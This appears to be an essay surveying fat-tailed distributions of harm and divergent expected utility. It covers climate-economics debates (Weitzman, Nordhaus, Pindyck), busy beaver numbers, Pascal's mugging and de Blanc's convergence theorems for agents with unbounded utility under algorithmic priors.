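Half of the expected badness comes from the worst fraction 2^(-1/(1 − b)) of bad outcomes. That fraction is a quarter if b is 1/2, one in 2,048 if b is 10/11, and about one in 10^30 if b is 0.99.

An exponential distribution, by comparison, has a thin tail, in which each increase of a fixed size divides the probability by the same factor. The worst fraction q of outcomes contributes a share q × (1 + ln(1/q)) of the expected loss. A lognormal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply, so that the natural logarithm of the result follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its tail falls more slowly than an exponential one but faster than any power law, so Conte and Kelly (2021), in a survey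 of environmental economics, call it heavy but not fat.

| Distribution of badness | Worst 1% | Worst 5% | Worst 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.6% | 20% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Power law, b = 1/2 | 10% | 22% | 32% | 0.33 |
| Power law, b = 2/3 | 22% | 37% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Power law, b = 10/11 | 66% | 76% | 81% | 0.83 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 26% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 64% | 76% | 0.84 |

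The last column shows the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Baumann offers it as an alternative, with a threshold of 0.75. It is a poor guide to the tail, because the exponential distribution and the power law with b = 2/3 have the same Gini coefficient, but the worst 1% of outcomes make up almost four times as large a share of the expected loss under the power law.

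The share formula ranks only bad outcomes, whereas Baumann ranks all futures. If only a tenth of futures contain any suffering, the worst 1% of all futures are the worst 10% of the bad ones. With b = 1/2, their share of the expected suffering is then 32%, rather than the 10% it would be if every future were bad. If fewer than 1% of futures are bad, the worst 1% contain all the suffering whatever the shape of the tail, so a high share may mean only that most futures contain none.

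### Is future suffering heavily skewed?

Baumann first considers harms other than future suffering. War casualties seem to follow a power law, and researchers often model natural disasters with heavy-tailed distributions too. It makes sense to concentrate on severe disasters, but few people worry about an earthquake that kills half the population. With crime, it isn't obvious whether the worst offenses do more total harm than the lesser ones. He concludes that common sense supports a moderate focus on worst cases, and then asks whether future suffering is different.

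One reason to think so is that most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so some could be many orders of magnitude worse. Baumann replies that wars and crimes also vary by many orders of magnitude. Another reason is that people have identified specific ways extreme suffering could happen, such as an agent carrying out a threat to cause it. Baumann thinks such large-scale threats are very unlikely to be carried out, and notes that people can tell equally detailed stories about a third world war. Uncertainty about our models could support either view, since it allows for extreme possibilities but also tends to even out the expected values of different scenarios.

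Present-day suffering gives little support to the idea that one source dominates. Baumann points out that industrial fishing, insect farming and accidental harm to animals may be comparable to factory farming, which some people consider by far the largest source.

Baumann's answer also depends on what counts as a future. If a future includes every fact about the outcome, uncertainty about the size of the universe could by itself make the distribution of suffering extremely unequal. He prefers to compare broad states of the world, defined by features such as which values are powerful and how well the main actors cooperate. He assigns each state the suffering we would expect in it, given our uncertainty about questions such as the size of the universe. This averaging removes much of the skew, and he accepts that extreme outcomes are more likely to dominate without it. A sum over programs does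 not average in this way, because each program determines the size of its world as well as what happens there.

Even with the averaging, Baumann's moderate conclusion is less secure than he suggests. He doubts that expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between world states, and he proposes a lognormal model without specifying σ. If those six orders of magnitude run from three standard deviations below the middle to three above, one standard deviation is a tenfold difference and σ is about 2.3. The worst 1% of futures then account for about 49% of expected suffering, which almost meets his own threshold. Four independent factors would produce this much spread if each had a standard deviation of only about threefold.

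He recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes, partly because we may be unable to do much about the worst futures. The conditions that cause so much suffering in those futures may also make it hard to prevent. The best use of resources depends on how much suffering each action prevents across all futures, weighted by probability.

### A fat tail can have many sources

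Even if the worst 1% of futures account for most expected suffering, they may have many different causes. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* makes this point about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. In one of its examples, a large collection of American English texts, just 135 words (0.27% of the vocabulary) make up half of all the words used. Similarly, preventing 135 different sources of suffering would not be a narrow project, even if they were a tiny share of all sources.

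The article also uses American incomes and wealth as examples. It reports that the top 1% of earners received about 6% of income in 2019, the top 7% received 25%, and the top 20% received about half. An exponential distribution gives almost the same shares (5.6%, 26% and 52%), so these figures don't illustrate a fat tail very well. Wealth is a better example. In 2007 the richest 1% owned 35% of it and the next 4% owned 27%, which is close to the shares under the lognormal distribution with σ = 2. The richest 1% includes more than three million people, who made their money in many different industries.

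The power law for programs supports the Center's conclusion. Suppose there is one bad program of each length. With b = 1/2, the shortest program contributes 29% of expected badness, and the shortest seven contribute about 90%. With b = 10/11, the shortest contributes only 6%, and the shortest 37 are needed to reach 90%. A heavier tail spreads expected badness over more programs because the greater badness of a longer program nearly makes up for its lower weight.

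The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that a broad strategy may do more good than a narrow one even when the tail is fat. Some actions, such as persuading more people to work on the problem, may reduce many kinds of suffering at once. A narrow strategy also has a good chance of being aimed at the wrong target, since the worst source of suffering may be one that we now consider unimportant or have not thought of. Baumann agrees that someone can accept that extreme outcomes dominate and still reject bets on particular scenarios. But the argument is weaker as a reason to ignore extreme outcomes altogether, because a broad strategy that does nothing about the worst 1% of outcomes may miss most of the expected loss.

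### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. Quiggin's *The importance of 'extremely unlikely' events* shows that the upper tail can dominate expected harm even when it is not fat. Quiggin takes the 90th percentile of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, to be at least twice the median. If damage rises with the square of warming, twice the warming does four times the damage. If the damage also makes people poor enough that each further loss of income hurts twice as much, the harm is eight times as great. If the other 90% of cases are about as harmful on average as the median case, the top 10% then account for 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 47%, of expected harm.

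In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman proved a more extreme result, which he called the dismal theorem. Uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary can make the expected value of preventing a loss infinite, even if that value would be finite for any known amount of variation.

Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let y be its natural logarithm, so a catastrophe is a large negative y. Weitzman uses a standard utility function in which one more unit of consumption is worth C^-η, where η measures aversion to risk and economists often set it at 2 or 3. Since C = e^y, the value of an extra unit is e^(-ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. If y follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation s, the probability of a very low y shrinks faster than this value grows, so the expected value of an extra unit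 is finite.

In practice we have to estimate s from n observations. Weitzman starts with a prior for s proportional to s^-k, where a larger k gives less weight to large values of s, and updates it on the data. Averaging the bell curves over the remaining uncertainty about s gives a Student-t distribution. Its tail falls only as a power of |y|, with exponent n + k. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite however large n is.

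The change is small in the middle of the distribution but enormous in the tail. With ten observations and k = 1, the probability of an outcome more than ten estimated standard deviations below the mean is about one in 1.3 million, compared with about 8 × 10^-24 under a bell curve with that standard deviation.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost all its consumption to reduce the risk. Weitzman doesn't recommend this. He sets a minimum level of consumption, which makes the expected value finite, and ties it to what people would pay to avoid a small risk of the end of civilization. But the answer then depends heavily on how much avoiding the end of civilization is worth, which nobody knows. Suppose η is 2 and the probability of the catastrophe is 0.5%. If avoiding the end of civilization is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, the utility function implies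 paying 83% of consumption to remove the risk. If it is worth 100 times, the figure is 33%.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects that an extra unit of consumption can't be infinitely valuable, even to people close to starvation. In his simple model, warming of T degrees Celsius reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. He compares an exponential distribution of warming with a power law, both of which give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045% under the exponential and 1.7% under the power law. The table shows this model's results for η = 2 if the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at a certain level of warming. That value is 1 with no warming.

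| Value stops rising at | Expected value, exponential | Expected value, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13 | infinite |

With a limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher expected value because it makes moderate warming more likely. A fat tail therefore matters only if outcomes keep getting worse far enough into the tail.

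### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance. Suppose a city is deciding how far buildings must be from a fault, planning first for earthquakes with a 1% chance per year, then for those with a 0.1% chance, and so on. If the required distance changes a lot but eventually levels off, the tail is weakly dominant. If it grows without limit, the tail is strongly dominant and there is no best policy. Baumann's measure describes weak dominance, and Weitzman's theorem describes strong dominance.

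Nordhaus argues that strong dominance needs special assumptions. With Weitzman's utility function and no lower limit on consumption, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^-1,000,000. A fat tail alone doesn't make expected utility infinitely negative. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of normal is proportional to c^a, this happens only if η is at least a + 1.

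To estimate a, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For declines of more than about 15%, he estimated a at 4.22. He calculates that if a were 3, η would have to be at least 4 for strong dominance, which is higher than economists usually find.

Nordhaus's estimates still allow weak dominance. Measured in utility, these losses follow a power law with b = (η − 1)/a. If η is 2 and a is 4.22, the worst 1% of economic disasters account for only about 3% of the expected loss. But for declines of more than 70%, he estimated a at only 2.36. If a were 2.36 for all disasters and η were 3, the worst 1% would account for about half of the expected loss. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, so the estimate for this part of the tail depends largely on one country's collapse.

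Nordhaus also disputes Weitzman's probabilities for extreme warming. Weitzman averaged the upper 5% points of 22 studies of climate sensitivity, but if the studies are partly independent, one should combine their whole distributions first, which would give a narrower result. Nordhaus also thinks ice cores covering 400,000 years suggest an upper limit of about 12°C for climate sensitivity. He points out that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include policy choices. If nothing we do can prevent the worst outcomes, they may make the expected loss infinite without affecting which action is best.

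Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had replied to an earlier version of these objections. He conceded that it isn't clear how to combine the studies, but said that most climate scientists would regard them as different models, not repeated measurements with the same one. He found even a 2% chance of a climate sensitivity above 6.4°C disturbing. His reply about the utility function was better. He pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of function in his own climate model, so if it gives unreasonable results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's conclusions are also in doubt. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

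### Estimating the tail index

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, tried to settle the question by estimating the tail index, the exponent of the power law that best fits the largest values (1/b in the share formula). If the index is below 1, the expected value is infinite. They applied the test to the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, and ran three well-known climate-economy models 100,000 times each with randomly chosen parameters.

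| Source of estimates | Tail index from the more reliable methods | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, Nordhaus's model | about 6 to 19 | finite |
| PAGE | about 3 to 4 | finite |
| FUND, low discount rates | mostly about 0.5 to 1 | probably infinite |
| FUND, high discount rates | mostly above 2 | probably finite |
| Published estimates | about 1.0 to 1.2 | uncertain |

Low discount rates give more weight to damage in the distant future, where uncertainty is greatest. The test's result also depends on how each model represents damage. In DICE, climate damage removes a fraction of income, whereas FUND subtracts damage from income, so damage can use up all of it. PAGE also subtracts damage, but it draws its parameters from ranges with fixed limits, which rule out the most extreme values in advance. The test therefore partly measures the modelers' assumptions.

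Anthoff and Tol could neither confirm nor reject the hypothesis that the expected value of the 2,786 published estimates, taken from 148 papers, is infinite. If the index is 1.2 and the power law holds throughout, the worst 1% account for about 46% of the expected value. If it is 1.08, they account for about 71%. Several estimates of the index have standard errors of about 0.3 to 0.5, so the data are not precise enough to distinguish these two cases from each other or from an infinite expected value. The published estimates also come from economists' models, so their spread reflects how much the models disagree, which may not match the real range of possible damage.

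### Learning about a tail without extreme cases

The average of any sample is finite, so it can't match an infinite expected value, but it can also be badly misleading when the expected value is finite. For the power law with b = 10/11, half the expected badness comes from the worst one in 2,048 cases. A sample of 200 independent cases has about a 91% chance of containing none of these. Samples that contain none will, on average, put the badness at about half its true expected value, and nothing in them will reveal the error. With b = 0.99, half the expected badness comes from the worst one in 10^30 cases, and no sample anyone could collect would contain one.

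Fitting a curve to the observed cases does not solve the problem. Pindyck's two distributions give the same chance of 4.5°C of warming, but their chances of 20°C differ by a factor of nearly 400. He knows of no data that could show which is right, and theoretical climate models can produce either kind of tail, depending on their parameters. The exponential curve fitted to the running times of small Turing machines failed in the same way.

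Weitzman states that for any fixed lower limit on consumption, enough data will bring the estimated expected value as close as we like to the true one, but that for any fixed amount of data, a low enough limit will make the estimate as large as we like. More observations therefore help only if we already have some idea of how bad the worst outcome can be. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would avoid this problem by changing the decision rule, but we would learn nothing about the tail.

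We can estimate the probability of a disaster we have never observed if we know enough about how it happens. Weitzman contrasts climate change with asteroid impacts. Astronomers can track orbits and geologists can estimate past collision rates, so he could give a large impact a fairly reliable probability of about one in a hundred million per year. He saw no comparable basis for estimating the chance of extreme warming, because greenhouse gases were rising faster than at any time in the ice-core record.

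Physical limits on how much suffering a future world can contain would make the expected total finite, but would not determine how much of that total comes from the worst 1% of futures. If nearly all futures contain far less suffering than the maximum, a very small chance of approaching the maximum could still account for most of the expected total.

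## Short programs with enormous outcomes, and why expected value diverges

The universal prior gives every program a weight that depends only on its length, and places no limit on how large an outcome the program can produce. Making an outcome larger hardly lengthens the program unless it adds detail. A program that records one arbitrary bit about each of a billion inhabitants needs a billion bits for that alone. If the inhabitants are identical, the program needs only one description and the number one billion, which takes a few dozen bits at most. Increasing the number to 10^100 adds almost no length, because 10^100 is about as easy to specify as 10^9.

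If badness grows with size and has no upper limit, the weights don't fall fast enough to keep expected badness finite. Copies of a single bad world were one example. Much weaker assumptions lead to the same result, and no penalty on program length is steep enough to avoid it.

### Up-arrow notation

Even 10^100 is tiny compared with the numbers a short program can specify. Mathematicians write larger numbers in the up-arrow notation that Donald Knuth introduced in 1976. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3^3. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, or tetration, so a↑↑b is a tower of b copies of a. Three arrows mean repeated tetration, or pentation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it.

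| Expression | Same as | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3↑↑3 | 3^27 | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑7,625,597,484,987 | a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3) | a chain of 3↑↑↑3 threes joined by double arrows |

Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) gives some idea of the scale. The number 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by 10 billion zeros, and printing it would take a stack of paper a thousand feet high. The number 10↑↑4 has far more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

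A few lines of code can define all of these operations at once. If each arrow then takes one character of ordinary text, or 8 bits, a third arrow divides the program's weight by 256. But it also increases the output from 7.6 trillion to a tower of 7.6 trillion threes.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) turns this into a problem for decision theory. A stranger asks for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The name refers to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God however unlikely God is to exist.

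Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is far less probable than its short English description suggests. For it to be true, our world would have to be a simulation running on a computer that can handle arbitrarily large programs, and the stranger would need some way to communicate with whoever operates it. A program for all this might be very long, but its length hardly depends on the number of victims. If the program takes a million bits, its weight is 2^-1,000,000, and a threat against just 3↑↑4 people would more than make up for that, because 3↑↑4 is about 2 to the power of 12 trillion.

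A familiar answer to Pascal's original argument is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward only atheists, and if all the rewards and punishments are infinite, they arguably cancel. Finite amounts cancel only if they are equal, so the decision whether to pay depends on the difference between the tiny probability that the people die if you refuse and the tiny probability that they die if you pay.

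Commenters on the essay disagreed about this difference. One thought that paying was as likely to kill the people as to save them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third said that someone who opens with an outrageous claim and stands to profit from it doesn't deserve that trust. These arguments may change the size or even the sign of the difference. But the threat matters unless the difference is smaller than roughly one in 3↑↑↑↑3, and no ordinary judgment about a stranger's honesty is that finely balanced. If paying seems to make the deaths slightly more likely, the threat still determines the decision, which is then not to pay.

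Yudkowsky would sooner question his understanding of rationality than pay the stranger, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation. He worried that an AI built to follow such calculations would lack the human instinct to dismiss the stranger.

The problem arises even without the stranger's threat, because the universal prior already includes programs in which refusing money, pressing a key or doing nothing has enormous consequences.

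### The busy beaver numbers

The busy beaver numbers show how large the results of short programs can get. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps taken by any n-state Turing machine that halts when started on a blank tape.

The number of machines with n states depends slightly on how halting instructions are counted. If a halting instruction can write either symbol and move either way, there are (4n + 4)^(2n) machines, which gives the 16,777,216 three-state machines in Scientific American's *Mathematicians Have Finally Found the Fifth ‘Busiest Beaver’*. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, count all halting instructions as the same, which reduces the totals for five and six states by a factor of about four.

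| States | Machines | Longest run before halting | Longest run divided by number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,736 | 6 | 3 × 10^-4 |
| 3 | 16,777,216 | 21 | 1 × 10^-6 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 107 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| 5 | 6.3 × 10^13 (about 2^46) | 47,176,870 (about 2^25) | 7 × 10^-7 |
| 6 | 2.3 × 10^17 (about 2^58) | more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) | practically the same as the longest run |

The last column shows how much the longest-running machine adds to the average running time of a randomly chosen machine, counting those that never halt as zero. The contribution is negligible with up to five states, but with six the longest running time is so large that dividing it by 2^58 makes no visible difference. From the first three rows alone, one might reasonably conclude that probability falls faster than running time grows.

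Blanchard and colleagues proved the exact value for five states with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, after reducing the problem to 181,385,789 machines. For six states, only a lower bound is known. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a contributor known as mxdys found the record-holding machine in June 2025. About 1,300 six-state machines were still undecided in October 2026, so S(6) may be larger than the current bound.

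Nobody could have predicted the growth of the record by extrapolating from earlier ones. In 2007 the step count of the longest known run had nearly 3,000 digits, and in 2010 it had more than 30,000. By the end of May 2022 the record had passed 10↑↑15, a power tower of fifteen tens. In June 2025 mxdys found a machine that runs for more than 10↑↑11,000,000 steps, and about a week later found the current record-holder.

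In a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Shawn Ligocki, who has held the record himself, explains how such a small machine can run for so long. The machine applies some function to a number on its tape and divides the result by a small number. It halts if it gets a particular remainder, and otherwise it repeats with the new number. The function amounts to multiplication in the five-state record-holder, exponentiation in the machine that passed 10↑↑15, and tetration in the newest one. A loop around addition gives multiplication, and a loop around multiplication gives exponentiation. Each further loop adds an arrow, and six states are enough for several loops.

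For any computable function f, S(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. Otherwise, some algorithm could compute, for each n, a number at least as large as S(n). We could then find out whether an n-state machine ever halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that would never halt. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

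A fixed piece of code can turn a Turing machine's running time into harm by running the machine, counting its steps and repeating something bad that many times. The code adds the same number of bits whichever machine it runs, so the badness of the worst n-bit programs also exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If we sum only over programs up to some maximum length, the result is finite, but it may depend almost entirely on which length we choose.

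### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc proved a general theorem of this kind in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). Yudkowsky had discussed a version of the mugging problem with him and others the year before. The theorem does not involve threats, simulations or copies of people.

An agent faces an unknown environment, represented by a function that takes the agent's action and returns a result, both natural numbers. The agent has tried finitely many actions and recorded the results. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with those records and returns a result for every action. De Blanc makes two further assumptions.

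- Every one of these hypotheses has a positive probability, and an algorithm can compute a positive number that the probability is at least as large as.
- The utility function U is unbounded and computable. (It is enough if the size of U always stays above some other function that is unbounded and computable.)

Let k be an action the agent hasn't tried. Its expected utility is

Σ p(f) × U(f(k)), over all hypotheses f,

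where p(f) is the probability of f. The theorem states that this sum does not converge.

The proof starts by numbering all programs. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the programs from 0 to x outputs when given k, ignoring those that never halt. B behaves much like a busy beaver function. For any computable function F, B(x) is greater than F(x) for infinitely many x.

To see why, suppose that B exceeded F only finitely often. We could then add a constant to F so that it was never below B. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program that computes its own number in the list. Let program s be one that computes s and outputs F(s) + 1 on every input. Program s is one of the programs from 0 to s, so B(s) is at least F(s) + 1, which contradicts F never being below B.

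Next, de Blanc turns each program in the list into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis made from program n works as follows.

1. For an action the agent has already tried, it returns the recorded result.
2. For any other action, it runs program n on k and gets some number v.
3. It goes through the possible results 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one whose utility is at least v in size, and returns that result.

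The search always succeeds if program n halts, because U is unbounded and computable. The resulting hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed and gives action k a utility with absolute value at least v. If we start from the program responsible for B(j), this absolute value is at least B(j).

These hypotheses may be very improbable, but a computable function limits how improbable they can be. By the first assumption, an algorithm can compute a positive lower bound on the probability of each one. Let q(j) be the largest value that 1 divided by this bound takes for the hypotheses made from programs 0 to j. Then q is computable, so B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, the hypothesis with utility of size B(j) or more has a probability of at least 1/q(j), and therefore

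p(f) × |U(f(k))| ≥ (1/q(j)) × B(j) ≥ 1.

Since B grows without limit, infinitely many different hypotheses must satisfy this inequality. A sum can converge only if its terms approach zero, but infinitely many terms in this sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so it doesn't converge. Rearranging the terms doesn't help, because every ordering includes all the large ones.

A bounded utility function always has finite expected utility, so a computable utility function has finite expected utilities under such a prior exactly when it is bounded.

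The theorem poses a worse problem than the mugging in one way. An agent that trusts the mugging calculation can at least conclude that it should pay. If the expected utility of every untried action is undefined, the agent can't use expected utility to decide what to do.

### Why a steeper penalty on length does not help

The expected value still diverges if the universal prior's weights fall faster, for example if an n-bit program gets a weight of 4^-n, 2^-(2^n) or even 1/(10↑↑n) instead of 2^-n. Each of these weights is positive and computable from the program's length, so q is still computable and B still exceeds it infinitely often. A steeper penalty only changes which terms are at least 1, and the first of them may come from a longer program.

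Suppose an n-bit program has weight 2^-(2^n), and a program that outputs m↑↑↑m takes C + 2 log2 m bits for some constant C. Its weight is then 2^-(2^C × m²). The exponent grows only as m², while m↑↑↑m is a tower of exponents whose height is itself an enormous tower, so the product of weight and size grows without limit. A penalty of 1/(n↑↑↑↑n) would keep the product bounded in this example, but a program could then use four or more arrows. The busy beaver function grows faster than any such penalty shrinks.

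The universal prior meets de Blanc's first assumption. A program's weight is easy to compute from its length, and Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of a hypothesis that predicted all the observations with certainty. The prior's incomputability therefore does not exempt it from de Blanc's result.

### A claimed counterexample

One attempted counterexample uses hypotheses numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives hypothesis i a probability of 3/4^i, so the probabilities add up to 1. The result under hypothesis i is always below 2^i. Utility equals the result, so it is unbounded, but the expected utility is less than the sum of 3 × 2^i/4^i, which is 3.

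The arithmetic is right, but the example includes too few hypotheses. De Blanc's theorem is about an agent that considers every computable function that fits its observations. If we change hypothesis 4's results only for actions the agent hasn't tried, the new function fits the observations just as well, so the agent has to give it a positive probability too. The same is true of all the functions in de Blanc's proof, which the example leaves out.

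The failure shows how strong the first assumption is. An agent that meets it cannot rule out that the laws of physics will hold on every day but one next year. Many people would give that hypothesis a probability of zero, and de Blanc suggests that perhaps not all computable environments should count. But the universal prior's guarantee of successful prediction depends on including every computable law. If we exclude some because they make the expected value diverge, and one of them is true, no amount of evidence will raise its probability above zero.

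We could instead divide each hypothesis's weight by the size of its utility. Hypothesis i would then contribute at most 2^-i, and the sum would converge. This prior escapes the theorem because it lacks the computable lower bound that the theorem requires. To compute one, we would need to know roughly how large a program's utility will be, which no algorithm can determine in general because the program may never halt. The requirement is restrictive because we must give each program a minimum probability before we know what it does. Penalties on running time or influence avoid the requirement in much the same way.

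The assumption about utility is easier to meet than it may sound. Nobody has written down a computable utility function for human values, but the proof requires only a method for finding, for any number, an outcome at least that good or bad. Anyone who thinks that torturing n people is always at least n times as bad as torturing one already has such a method.

### An agent that keeps acting

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that, like AIXI, repeatedly acts and receives an observation from its environment. Each observation may depend on everything the agent has done so far. A policy determines what the agent does after any history. Utility depends on the entire infinite sequence of observations.

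No algorithm can read all of an infinite sequence, so the paper uses a new definition of unbounded utility. A utility function is computably unbounded from above if, for any number m, an algorithm can find a finite beginning that guarantees a utility above m however the sequence continues. For example, suppose utility is the number of 1s the agent sees before the first 0, or some fixed finite value if a 0 never comes. Any sequence that begins with a million 1s and then a 0 has a utility of a million.

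The proof has the same structure as before. For each large number B(j), de Blanc builds an environment that reproduces the agent's past observations and then produces a sequence of observations with a utility of at least B(j), whatever the agent does. The computable lower bound on the prior ensures that infinitely many of these environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility. The results for every policy follow.

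| Utility function | Expected utility of every policy |
|---|---|
| Computably unbounded from above | undefined or plus infinity |
| Computably unbounded from below | undefined or minus infinity |
| Both | undefined |

De Blanc thinks the paper's most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on observations. He compares this to caring about how family and friends appear, but not about the family and friends themselves. If utility depends on unobserved facts, the 2009 theorem doesn't apply directly, and whether the expected value is finite depends on the utility function.

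### Happy lives beyond our observations

Kaarel's *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note, gives a concrete example in which value doesn't depend on anyone's observations. It assumes that value is proportional to the number of happy lives, even if they are identical. Consider a program that

- contains a complete list of everything you have observed so far,
- contains a simulation of one long, happy human life,
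- computes m↑↑↑m in a workspace, for some chosen number m, and
- runs the happy life that many times.

The program fits all your observations because it simply lists them. Everything except m takes some fixed number of bits, C, and specifying m takes about log2 m more. The program's weight is therefore about 2^-C/m, and its contribution to expected value is

2^-C × (m↑↑↑m)/m.

(On a prefix-free machine, specifying m takes slightly more than log2 m bits, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

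C is huge because the program includes every observation of a lifetime. Suppose C is 10^17 bits. For m = 1 the expression (m↑↑↑m)/m is 1, and for m = 2 it is 2, so the first two contributions are negligible. But for m = 3, m↑↑↑m is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. A tower of five threes is larger than 2^(10^17), so the third contribution is enormous, and the later ones keep growing.

The construction uses no busy beaver function and no program whose halting is in doubt. It distinguishes between the program's workspace and the part that counts as a real world, which Kaarel admits is odd metaphysics. He thinks he could probably drop this distinction, since computing a large number shouldn't change a world's value very much. To avoid assuming that the value of identical lives adds up, he suggests having the program search possible worlds until it finds one with a high enough value, then run it.

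He notes that if the program has to simulate worlds to evaluate them, it may create suffering along the way, so it needs a way to prove that a world is good without running it. He also notes that a computer that has simulated a life once could look up the stored result instead of simulating the life again, and it isn't clear that doing so creates a second life. These doubts about which programs contain many lives are reasonable, but they only require a more careful program. Any fixed addition to the program's length just increases C, so the sum still diverges.

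### Utility equal to complexity

De Blanc's 2009 paper mentions a utility function that is unbounded but not computable, in which the utility of a sequence of observations is its Kolmogorov complexity. He states that any policy then has finite expected utility.

Whether this is true depends on the prior. His paper gives an example in which the i-th program in a list has weight 2^-i. If the list is ordered by length, program i is only about log2 i bits long, so this prior penalizes length much more steeply than the universal prior does. The millionth program is about 20 bits long, but its weight is 2^-1,000,000 instead of about 2^-20. For a fixed policy, the sequence of observations that program i produces has a complexity of at most a little more than log2 i, because the number i is enough to specify the program. The sum of 2^-i × log2 i is finite, so the claim holds for this prior, at least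 for policies that an algorithm can carry out.

It appears to fail with weights of 2^-length. For each number n, consider an environment that reproduces the observations so far, then shows n 1s, and then shows 0s forever. Its weight is at least a constant times m(n), the universal prior of n. The sequence has a complexity of at least K(n) minus a constant, because a program that produces the sequence can easily be changed into one that counts the 1s. Expected utility is therefore at least a constant times

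Σ m(n) × K(n),

apart from a finite correction. This is the sum that made the mean length of a random program infinite, so the expected utility is infinite for every policy.

In this example, a steep enough penalty on length can make the sum finite. An outcome's complexity can never be much greater than the length of a program that produces it, so no short program has an enormous utility. With a computable unbounded utility function, however, some short programs do have enormous utilities, and a penalty based only on length gives them the same weight as other programs of the same length.

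### Do remote possibilities cancel?

*The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle*, a 2011 essay, argues that very improbable outcomes contribute almost nothing to expected utility, however good or bad they are. Under this principle, the contribution of any set of futures goes to zero as the set's probability does, whatever the utility function.

The essay's argument concerns programs longer than the agent's record of observations. Such a program can list the record and then continue in any way. The essay says that cause and effect break down in most of the worlds these programs describe. After you pay the mugger, the universe may dissolve into noise, a god may send you to heaven or hell, or the mugger may turn into jellybeans. Since the good and bad results are random, they should add up to zero.

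The principle is true if utility is bounded. If no outcome's utility exceeds M in absolute value, futures with a total probability of p contribute at most p × M to expected value, which goes to zero as p does. The principle is false if utility is unbounded. If outcome n has a probability of 2^-n and a utility of 4^n, it contributes 2^n, which grows as the outcome becomes less probable.

Randomness doesn't make the contributions cancel either. If a million independent contributions each have size s and a random sign, their total is typically about 1,000 times s, which is far less than a million times s but still far more than any single contribution. When the sizes vary as much as busy beaver numbers do, the total may depend almost entirely on its largest term. The average of a large sample reliably settles only if there is a finite expected value for it to approach, and the argument was supposed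 to establish that such a value exists.

The problem comes mainly from short programs rather than long, chaotic ones. A short program can reproduce the record from simple laws, using far fewer bits than a list would take, and add an instruction to do something 3↑↑↑3 times. It therefore has far more weight than any particular program that lists the whole record.

The essay is right that we often have no reason to think an action will have enormous good effects rather than enormous bad ones. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that typing QWERTYUIOP might conceivably cause a catastrophe outside our simulation, but might just as well prevent one. In everyday decisions this is a good enough reason to ignore both possibilities. If the stakes are limited and the two probabilities are nearly equal, the expected good and harm almost cancel. If the stakes have no limit, the probabilities would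 have to be exactly equal to ensure this, and not knowing which is larger doesn't make them equal.

A better attempt at cancellation is to compare two actions by subtracting their utilities under each hypothesis before summing over hypotheses. In both de Blanc's proofs and Kaarel's construction, the enormous utility arrives whatever the agent does, so it would cancel.

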